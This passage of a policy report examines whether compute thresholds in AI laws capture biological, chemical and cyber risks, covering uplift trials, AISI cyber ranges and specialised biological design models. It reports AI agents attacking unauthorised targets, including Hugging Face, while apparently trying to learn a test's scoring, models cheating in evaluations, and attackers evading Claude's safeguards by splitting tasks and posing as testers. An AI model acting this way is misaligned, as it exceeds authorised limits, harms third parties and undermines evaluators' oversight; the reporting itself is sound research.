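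Developers ran or commissioned most of these tests, and they also wrote the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons, so the November decision may not have applied quite the same standard as the one in April. Outside scrutiny is growing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and the firm Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Anthropic still decided the rating. Trials with people were still uncommon in mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven companies and lists a trial only for Anthropic, though OpenAI and Meta had tested people with earlier models. Anthropic's trial compared groups of 8 to 10 people who had two days to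 draft a weapons plan, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results.

There is much less evidence on chemical weapons than on biological ones. The laboratory trial and the virology exam cover only biology, and Anthropic's thresholds combine the two kinds of weapon, so its ratings don't show how much a model helps with chemistry alone. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), people who work on biological risks fear that AI could put crimes like Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack within reach of more groups, but they are not describing a measured effect. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a study in which teams planned fictitious biological or chemical attacks with and without the model. The study found no significant uplift, but it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

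The Irish Times also mentions a real case of terrorists using AI for weapons. University of Cambridge researchers found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude and several other chatbots for purposes that included designing explosive devices. The case did not involve chemical or biological weapons, and the weapons clause in SB 53 does not cover this kind of help.

### Does the ability depend on scale?

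A compute threshold works well here only if biological ability rises with training compute and smaller models remain well behind. Anthropic's ratings are consistent with the first condition. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a model from its less capable tier, gives limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain about this. It gave the stronger Opus 5 a CB-1 rating. But Sonnet and Opus are one company's product tiers, which don't measure training compute, so both models could be on the same side of 10^26 FLOP.

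A proper comparison would test small models, open-weight models and the largest models on the same biology questions in the same format, with safeguards off, and relate each model's score to its training compute. Developers' separate reports are a poor substitute. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, leaves out the virology questions that require images, by its count 172 of 279, so a score on the remaining 107 can't fairly be compared with another developer's score on the whole test. The improvement in models since 2025 doesn't isolate the effect of scale either, because developers changed training methods and data as well as compute.

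When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold US state laws use to define a frontier model. Some of the models that worried their own developers may therefore have been below the threshold. If so, another developer could build a model with the same ability without taking on any of the special duties in California, New York or Illinois.

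## How much do large models add to cyberattacks?

A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so a model that can write and run code can carry out the steps itself instead of explaining them to someone. Researchers can therefore test a model by letting it attack a simulated network, which is much quicker than watching novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks.

### From one flaw to a whole network

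An attacker first looks for a flaw, such as a programming mistake that lets an outsider send commands to a machine. The most valuable flaws are those the software's makers don't know about, because no fix exists yet. The attacker then needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain access, and writing one can take more skill than finding the flaw. To steal important data or shut a company down, the attacker usually has to move from the first machine to others, gaining passwords and permissions without being noticed.

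Simple tests cover one skill at a time. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out many connected steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before their release, has built several. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step route from initial access to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

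These ranges test what a model can do alone and don't compare people who have the model with people who don't, so they don't measure uplift. The Last Ones is also easier than most real targets because the model starts with access to the network, the designers have planted a route through it, and no security team responds to alarms.

### Results on the ranges

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

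In May, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which finished 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the increase from 3 to 6 could be chance. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI also estimates how quickly these abilities are growing. On a separate set of narrower exercises, it measures each task's length by the time a human expert would take, then calculates the length of the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

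The direction of this trend is more certain than its speed. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The latest models solve nearly all of the longest tasks, so the tasks can no longer be used to find where the models start to fail. Some successes may also overstate the models' ability, because AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

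A harder range followed in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated research company with stronger security and no planted attack route. The model had to take control of the research network without any login details. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Both models devised techniques that AISI had not seen on earlier ranges.

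The network was still easier to attack than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main reasons: a configuration error let the models reach protected systems from the start, one of the usual Windows defences was off, and no security staff were watching. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling", and a larger budget or a skilled human partner could improve them.

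Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's authority on cyber defence, took a position between these two readings. He said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, a judgement that reflects how poor ordinary security is as much as what the models can do.

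### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Under OpenAI's 2025 definition, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High", the level below, seven months earlier.

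Outside tests partly support the rating. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities, tests them on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement in one generation, but Astra still failed most of the medium challenges, so it is far from being able to break into any target. Zero Energy fits the second part of OpenAI's definition better, although its target was a simulation.

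Another concern is whether a model with this rating attacks only what its user has authorised. OpenAI says that Astra is better than Sol at staying within what it was authorised to do, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. However, AISI found that in simulated cyber exercises, Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings can be true, because a model that behaves well on ordinary programming may behave differently when its task is to break into something.

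### Attacks on real targets

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, for espionage. The group tried to break into the systems of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points in each operation. The attackers got around the model's safeguards by splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless and claiming to be security testers.

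The group relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools, so the campaign is better evidence that AI saves labour than that it enables new kinds of attack. A few operators could pursue dozens of targets at once. The model also made mistakes, such as returning passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders cannot easily verify its percentages.

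On 11–13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cyber test in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person chose the target. METR, which investigated for OpenAI's August report, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

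That summer, AISI had a similar problem in one of its own evaluations. It had given agents internet access to download tools and named several systems they were not to attack. There were 19 unauthorised events. OpenAI says that 2 of them involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for the rest. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that some of these actions targeted real people and organisations, but that AISI knew of no real-world harm. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access.

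In both incidents, much of the danger came from running a model, perhaps in hundreds of copies, with access to real systems, and training compute does not measure how many copies are run or what they can access.

Criminals have begun to automate attacks with cheaper models. ARTEX is a free program, first published in July 2026, that directs a team of AI agents to break into a target its user describes in plain language. It contains no model of its own and can connect to Claude, GPT or open-weight models. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that attackers with little expertise have used it against many industries since August. Some intrusions took less than three hours from first targeting to privileged access. One campaign stole about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions. Another used a backup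 service to gain access to more than 2,250 of its customers.

On the attackers' machines they examined, investigators most often found DeepSeek's Flash models, the Chinese developer's smaller and cheaper line. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards in this kind of work. So ARTEX's users often choose smaller models, although the program can use the most capable ones. ARTEX's developer withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate.

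Officials in Britain also describe a rapid rise. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, and mentions a major attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Attacks may not have grown as fast as reports, because victims may have become more likely to look for AI and report it. People can also be too quick to blame AI. When Microsoft 365, several banks and US air traffic were disrupted in mid-November, within days of the FBI's warning, some people suspected ARTEX. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence of a link.

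None of the public accounts of these incidents reports deaths, or damage near $1 billion, so none appears to have reached the severity that the US laws require. The biggest past attacks were so costly because they spread through something many organisations shared. NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage this way in 2017, without AI. The ARTEX attack on a backup service used a similar route on a much smaller scale. An attack above the threshold is therefore plausible, but the evidence so far shows AI making familiar attacks faster and more numerous. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that this will continue, with attacks growing in speed, scale and efficiency while attackers' goals change little. The agency's chief has nonetheless predicted AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

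### How far behind are smaller and open models?

If cyber ability depended mainly on training compute, the strongest models would have a lasting lead over those trained with much less. AISI measured part of this lead in July 2026 by matching open-weight models with closed models that scored about the same and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind closed models. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

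On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, however, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than Opus 4.5. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, came out on 16 July 2026, and its developer planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with AISI's American counterpart, makes this comparison possible:

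| Model on The Last Ones | Weights | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US models by July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 had five months earlier, but the leading models were well ahead by then. The gap in ability can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same. AISI cautions that its estimate can't show whether open models will make the same sudden jump in ability as Mythos and GPT-5.5.

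The lag is only a rough guide to the effect of size, because the leading closed developers don't publish their training compute. DeepSeek publishes enough to estimate it. The company reports that V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 33 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use, the "six" rule gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, about a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion parameters in use and 32 trillion tokens, comes to 2.5 × 10^24, or a fortieth. Later training adds to these totals, but probably not enough to bring either model near the threshold.

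A model well below the 10^26 threshold equalled the leading closed models of five months earlier on narrow cyber tasks, and the favourite model family among ARTEX's users includes an even smaller model. This makes it hard to treat 10^26 as the point where cyber danger begins, though it fits better with the weaker claim that new abilities appear first in the largest models. The closed models have led on every AISI measure so far, and their lead is largest on the most demanding attacks.

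Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes that advantage to a general adaptability that open models can lack even when they score well. He writes that people in the industry call it "big model smell" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). He has a commercial interest in the idea because Anthropic sells large closed models, but Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reaches a similar conclusion from test results. It finds that Kimi K3 falls short more in working reliably through a long operation and recovering from setbacks than in basic security knowledge.

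Factors other than size may also matter. The newer Mythos version did better than the first, although it was not a new generation of model. Models also get further on The Last Ones when AISI lets them process more tokens, and they were still improving at the limit of 100 million. An attacker with a smaller model can therefore make up some of the difference by running it longer, and lower prices make this easier. A full-length attempt at the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

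### Finding a flaw and confirming one

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, its most striking examples were old flaws the model had found in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The security company AISLE then gave the relevant pieces of code to much smaller models. All eight it tried, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters per token, recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a leading example.

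AISLE concluded that the system built around a model matters more than the model. It sells such a system, so it has an interest in that conclusion, just as Anthropic has an interest in presenting Mythos as exceptional. AISLE also acknowledged that it had already picked out the faulty function and often supplied hints about its context, so the test skipped the hardest part of the search. An operating system contains millions of lines of code, and Anthropic reported spending almost $20,000 on about a thousand runs of the search that found the OpenBSD flaw and several dozen others.

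A small model could still search a large program if other software fed it one function at a time. This works only if the model can also recognise sound code. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions and one is faulty. If the model wrongly flags 1% of the sound functions, a person would have to sort through about 1,000 false alarms to find the flaw. A larger model that wrongly flags one in 10,000 would produce about 10. The success rate on known flaws does not measure false alarms, so AISLE's result shows that small models can confirm a flaw someone has pointed to, but not that they would have found it unaided.

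Exploiting a known flaw is a different task, and the gap between models on it was wide in July. The joint British and American test gave models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. On average, the strongest US models turned 20 of them into exploits that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 turned none. This was a preliminary test of one piece of software, but it suggests that an attacker who already knows about a flaw may still gain a lot from the largest models.

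### The case for defenders

The same search that helps an attacker find a way into software can help its maker find and fix the flaw. Makers also have advantages, such as the full source code and permission to test their systems as often as they like. The best public example is Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser. In early 2026 it fixed 22 security flaws that Opus 4.6 had found. It then fixed 271 in a single release with the help of Mythos Preview. Mozilla said a top human researcher could have found all of them, which suggests that the model mainly made expert work more plentiful.

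Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected companies, not to the public, through Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a testing alliance with rival AI laboratories and other firms. The public version of OpenAI's Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full abilities. Both companies evidently believed that releasing everything at once would help attackers before defenders had time to prepare.

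Restricted access gives defenders that time. AISI's estimate of the lag suggests they have about half a year before open models offer similar abilities, without safeguards that their developers can enforce. During that period, the benefit goes mainly to organisations that receive access and can act on what they find. A browser maker can send a fix to its users in days, but a hospital with equipment that its supplier no longer updates may have no fix to install, even if a model identifies every flaw. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who compare the old and new code to find the flaw, so anyone slow to install it is in more danger than before. Restrictions on customers also do not prevent incidents such as the one at Hugging Face, where the developer's own agents carried out the attack.

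Much of the NCSC's advice to organisations is old, such as taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, protecting administrators' accounts, and keeping tested backups. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a more demanding recommendation, to deal with flaws within hours instead of days. Haigh expects open models to reach Astra's level of cyber ability during 2027. Once they do, OpenAI's restrictions on Astra will no longer keep that ability from attackers.

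## Which small specialised systems could cause severe harm outside these laws?

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Apart from the targeting software in military drones, the best candidates are models that help scientists design proteins, genomes and chemicals. Most of these can't hold a conversation, and even the largest took far less computation to train than the minimum for coverage under the American laws.

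### What biological and chemical models do

A biological AI model learns from biological data much as a language model learns from text. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each building block, and DNA as a string made from four letters. After training on millions of these strings, a model can complete or alter them in ways that resemble what occurs in nature. Scientists use such models to predict the shape a protein will fold into or the effect of a mutation, and to design new proteins that attach to a chosen target.

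Molecule-design models do similar work with the small molecules that make up most drugs. They propose structures and score each one for properties such as how strongly it should act on a particular protein. Chemists then make and test the most promising ones.

The main worry about chatbots is that they will give novices knowledge that experts already have. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that some biological models could instead extend what experts can do, making deadlier attacks possible. This also makes the models harder to test. Testers can check a chatbot's answer about a known pathogen against what specialists know, but someone would have to make a new virus to find out whether its design works. Refusals are also harder to apply, because a chatbot's safeguards can judge a request written in words, whereas the input to a protein model may be a string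 of letters with no stated purpose.

The same output is often useful for both defence and attack. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* (Aharony, 2026) reports that a model trained only on sequences from before 2020 predicted 66% of the common mutations that later appeared in one important part of the COVID-19 virus. Vaccine developers want such forecasts to prepare for new variants, and someone trying to get around a vaccine would want them too.

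### Why data can matter more than compute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the training compute of large models, finds that AI progress in biology depends less on compute than on the availability and quality of data, and that compute may matter even less for the abilities attackers would want.

Developers of language models can collect trillions of words from the internet, but much biological data comes from slow and expensive experiments. The Protein Data Bank, the training source that Epoch AI found most often, contains protein structures that scientists have largely worked out one at a time in the laboratory. DNA sequences are far more plentiful, but a sequence alone doesn't show what the DNA does in a living cell.

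Aharony writes that in several classes of biological model, larger models do not consistently outperform smaller ones in tests. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) cites a November 2025 comparison in which specialised models predicted gene activity better than general-purpose DNA models did, although fine-tuning may close the gap.

This weakens the first premise behind compute thresholds, that ability rises with training compute. A laboratory could train a small model on new measurements and give it an ability that a much larger model lacks, with almost no change in total FLOP. But researchers have not settled what drives improvement in these models, and Aharony treats it as an open question.

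Scarce data could also keep some abilities from spreading. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company, attributes large gains in its latest system to private data and methods. Teran expects such data may concentrate the best models in wealthy companies. A compute threshold might miss those companies' models too, since their advantage comes from the data.

### Who builds these models

Epoch AI searched about 34,000 papers and catalogued 1,196 models released since September 2024, including frontier language models with uses in biology. Universities produced the great majority of the models, but companies produced a much larger share of the 72 that Epoch AI considers notable.

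Most of the models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Estimates of training compute exist for only a small subset and range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. The low end would take a single A100 chip about five minutes at peak speed, and the high end is a hundredth of the American threshold.

In Epoch AI's figures, only 3.2% of all the models have any documented safeguards. The share is 95% among the frontier language models and 1.4% (fewer than 20 models) among the others. Some developers may have safeguards that their papers don't mention. Many models also need none, since a tool that sorts harmless sequences or checks data quality offers little to an attacker. The figures therefore don't measure how many dangerous models lack safeguards.

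Existing safeguards may also fail. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded certain viral sequences from its training data. Because its weights are open, a user can fine-tune it on such sequences and may restore the ability that the exclusion was meant to remove. Fine-tuning is already routine in this field. In the database, 253 models (about one in five) started from somebody else's model, most often one from the ESM-2 family of protein models. A small team can therefore build on a large training run without paying for it.

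RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify the tools that deserve most concern. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes how reviewers found 1,131 tools developed in 76 countries. They narrowed these to 367 that might have leading abilities, then assessed 57 of those for how useful they could be to an attacker and how mature and available they were. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the results:

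- 13 tools rated "Red", meaning high concern
- 15 rated "Amber", meaning that they call for a case-by-case follow-up

The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the Red tools are open source, so their developers cannot recall them.

The reviewers chose the 57 finalists to represent the most advanced tools across eight fields, so their results don't show that nearly a quarter of all biological AI models are dangerous. The index is mainly useful for deciding which tools to test more closely. Aharony points out that a catalogue can record a model's size and safeguards without showing what someone could do with it.

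### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery model

The best-known demonstration comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company. After it was invited to speak at a Swiss arms-control conference about how people might misuse its methods, its staff redirected their drug-design model towards toxic substances. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the model proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than VX.

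When the company published the result, King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) described all 40,000 molecules as highly toxic. For the new ones, the company had only its software's predictions, because nobody made or tested any of them. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, concludes more narrowly that the experiment showed how easily someone can turn such a model towards harm, but did not establish that the molecules were poisonous.

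It is also unclear what a terrorist would gain from a new agent. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) notes that traditional chemical weapons remain easier to make than new ones, and that a new agent used as a weapon would still be illegal under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (Hunter, 2024), the security scholar Margaret Kosal says that even a known agent is difficult to make and handle safely, and that a substance nobody has studied is harder still.

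The demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a mass-casualty attack is likely. It is much stronger evidence that regulators could miss a dangerous system. Under a law aimed at large training runs, even one that makes cloud companies report them, regulators would not detect a drug-discovery model running overnight on an old computer.

### Redesigned proteins and DNA screening

Someone who wants to make a protein from a computer design usually orders the matching DNA from a specialised company. Some of these companies screen orders for similarity to known dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this screening with open-source design software in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The software produced altered versions of hazardous proteins that the screening programs could not reliably detect. WBHM's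 *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports more than 75,000 of these variants.

The researchers developed and distributed a fix that greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work, but the updated programs still missed a small fraction of them.

The study was done entirely on computers, so it did not show that the undetected proteins would have been harmful. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) examined this in the laboratory, using safe proteins as stand-ins. Redesigned proteins could have nearly the same predicted shape as the original without doing the same job. The researchers concluded that current design software cannot reliably alter a protein so that it evades screening and still works. Three people worked on both studies.

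"Reliably" leaves some room for concern, because an attacker might need only one version that works. But finding it would mean making and testing many that don't, and Ikonomova and colleagues found that such testing takes considerable time, skill and money. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) also finds that laboratory tests are still needed to learn whether a designed protein or molecule works.

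### Viruses designed with Evo

Another research group went beyond single proteins and used fine-tuned versions of the Evo models to write the complete genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The group made 285 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses that infected and killed *E. coli* in the laboratory. Some of the 16 differed enough from known bacteriophages that they could plausibly count as new species, according to Aharony.

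This is the strongest of the three demonstrations because the researchers made the viruses and saw that they worked. But the viruses attack bacteria, and the experiment does not show that a model could design one that infects people. Evo 2's training data excluded certain viral sequences, and Aharony says it is still unclear how well a model trained without viral sequences can handle them.

Only 5.6% of the designs produced a working virus, and a skilled team still had to make and test all 285. Aharony suspects that design accuracy will get much closer to 100%, which would remove much of this work. In Teran's more restrained account of early 2026, experts described steady refinement of protein and genome models, and new evaluations found that the models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations.

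### Applying the laws to Evo 2

Evo 2 is a useful test because it is among the largest biological AI models, so if the laws miss it, they miss nearly all the others. It comes from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California. The model has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, each of which counts as one token. By the "six" rule:

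6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate is approximate, because the rule fits ordinary dense language models best and Evo 2 has a different internal design. But the actual figure would have to be more than four times the estimate to reach the EU's threshold, and about 45 times the estimate to reach the American one.

| Law or proposal | Evo 2's training compute | Other tests | Covered? |
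|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | 22 times the 10^23 line for biological models | Must train mainly on biological sequences, which it did | No; it would have qualified, but the order ended the month before its release |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 22% of 10^25 FLOP | Must be general-purpose, which it is not under the Commission's rule of thumb | No |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 2.2% of 10^26 FLOP | Training must cost over $100 million | No |
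| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | 2.2% of 10^26 FLOP | Must be a foundation model, which is arguable; revenue over $500 million adds duties | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 2.2% of 10^26 FLOP | Revenue and AI spending add duties | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill | 22% of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold that Sacks criticised | Large AI revenue or research spending, if the bill keeps its framework's minimums | No |

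In Europe, the type of model matters as well as its size. Evo 2 is well above 10^23 FLOP, but the Commission's rule of thumb leaves it out because it generates DNA. If the Commission took the broader view in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the model could come under the Act's ordinary duties, but it still wouldn't be presumed to pose systemic risk. The Act's separate category of "high-risk" systems wouldn't help much either. Halstead explains that this category depends on what a system is meant to do and on a list of sensitive uses such as hiring and credit. Biological weapons are not on the list, and no ordinary developer would give them as the intended use.

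American state laws exempt Evo 2 because its training used less compute than their threshold, regardless of whether a DNA model counts as "designed for general output". Even a drug company earning $50 billion a year could train an identical model without taking on any duties for it under SB 53.

The exemption would apply even if the model contributed to the kind of disaster these laws describe. Suppose someone used Evo 2 to help design a biological weapon that killed 60 people. The weapon and the death toll would fit SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but that definition covers only harm from frontier models, so the law would not have required anyone to assess the danger in advance.

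Biological models could grow and improve for years while staying below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A model with 40 billion parameters would need to train on about 417 trillion letters of DNA to reach it, 45 times as many as Evo 2 did. A larger model would need less data, but if data limits these models as much as Epoch AI believes, developers have little reason to use that much computation.

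### The threshold that ended in January 2025

Executive Order 14110 addressed this problem by setting a lower threshold for models trained "primarily on biological sequence data". The threshold was 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the level for other models. Developers of models above it had the order's usual reporting duties.

Few models met the rule's criteria. Halstead's appendix lists three publicly known models that exceeded 10^23 FLOP at the time of writing: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica. In the main text, however, he writes that the rule might apply to only one existing model. Galactica may explain part of the discrepancy, because Meta trained it mainly on scientific text, so it would probably have failed the rule's data-type test.

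Evo 2 would have qualified easily, but it came out in February 2025, the month after Trump rescinded the order. None of the three state laws has a lower threshold for biological models.

Even this threshold would have missed most of the field. A protein model with one billion parameters, a typical size in Epoch AI's database, would need nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP. The threshold would not have covered molecule-design models of any size if they were trained on chemical structures, which are not biological sequences. The order would have helped officials identify the largest biological models, but it was a poor way to find the most dangerous ones if danger depends more on data and purpose than on compute.

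### Do these models need expert users?

The main argument against worrying about biological AI models is that few people can use them. Halstead says novices would probably fail because the work takes both scientific knowledge and programming skill. Users would also have to make what they design. Ian Haydon of the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design says in Hunter's article that "no computationally designed biomolecule can possibly cause harm unless it is physically produced". Anyone who can do that has already overcome the laboratory obstacles that stopped most novices in Active Site's trial.

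That greatly reduces the number of potential attackers, but those who remain are the people a design model would help most. Halstead writes that thousands of people can already make viruses from scratch without AI. Presumably very few of them want to hurt anyone. If one did, a model that improved the virus's design would help them more than a chatbot explaining techniques they already knew.

Using these systems may also require less computing skill than it once did. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* describes machine learning in chemistry as increasingly open to anyone with a computer and basic coding knowledge. In biology, Teran finds that coding agents have made the software behind specialised models easier to use. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers lower barriers the most immediate danger and attributes them to language models and open-source biological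 tools together.

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested how far general-purpose agents could replace an expert user. They asked seven leading models to choose suitable biological tools for given tasks and to carry out simple exercises with two tools that the Global Risk Index rates as a high priority. Many of the models scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but they did worse when the question described a realistic biological project. The models could operate both tools to some extent, but most made mistakes from one attempt to the next.

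Lee and colleagues did not check whether the protein designs would work, so the study measures the ability to run the software and gives little evidence of how dangerous the designs are. It does suggest that the need for expertise is a temporary barrier. The closed models often refused to answer questions about risky tasks, so for now their safeguards provide some of the protection that the biological models lack.

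If attackers come to depend on a general-purpose model to run these tools, the frontier laws become somewhat more useful, because the developer of a covered model would have to consider this kind of help when assessing catastrophic risk. But an expert can run the tools without an agent, and a novice could use an open-weight model that is below the threshold, as DeepSeek V4-Pro appears to be.

### Will general-purpose models replace them?

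Aharony suggests that general-purpose models may learn to reason about DNA and proteins as well as they do about text. Separate safety work on biological models would then soon add little, and compute thresholds would make more sense in biology, because the most capable biological design tools would also be frontier models. The EU's AI Act could cover such models too, as Halstead expects future systems that combine a language model with advanced biological abilities to count as general-purpose under the Act.

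Companies are moving towards language models that use specialised tools. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery that connects to more than 50 scientific tools and databases, and limited it to approved users. But such models still depend on the specialised tools they call. Teran reports that purpose-built models still outperform large biological foundation models on specific tasks, and Aharony says it is unknown whether the differences between biological data and text will persist.

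The forecast is therefore a weak reason to leave specialised models out of the law today. Even if it proves correct, the open models that people have already downloaded will still work, and anyone with suitable data will be able to fine-tune them further.

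## Can dangerous capability move below the threshold?

Most biological AI models are outside these laws because training them never took anything near 10^26 FLOP. General-purpose models can also end up outside, because an ability that once took a huge training run later needs a much smaller one. This happens even if no one is trying to avoid the law, because computation is expensive and developers constantly look for ways to get the same results with less of it.

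### Why the same ability needs less training over time

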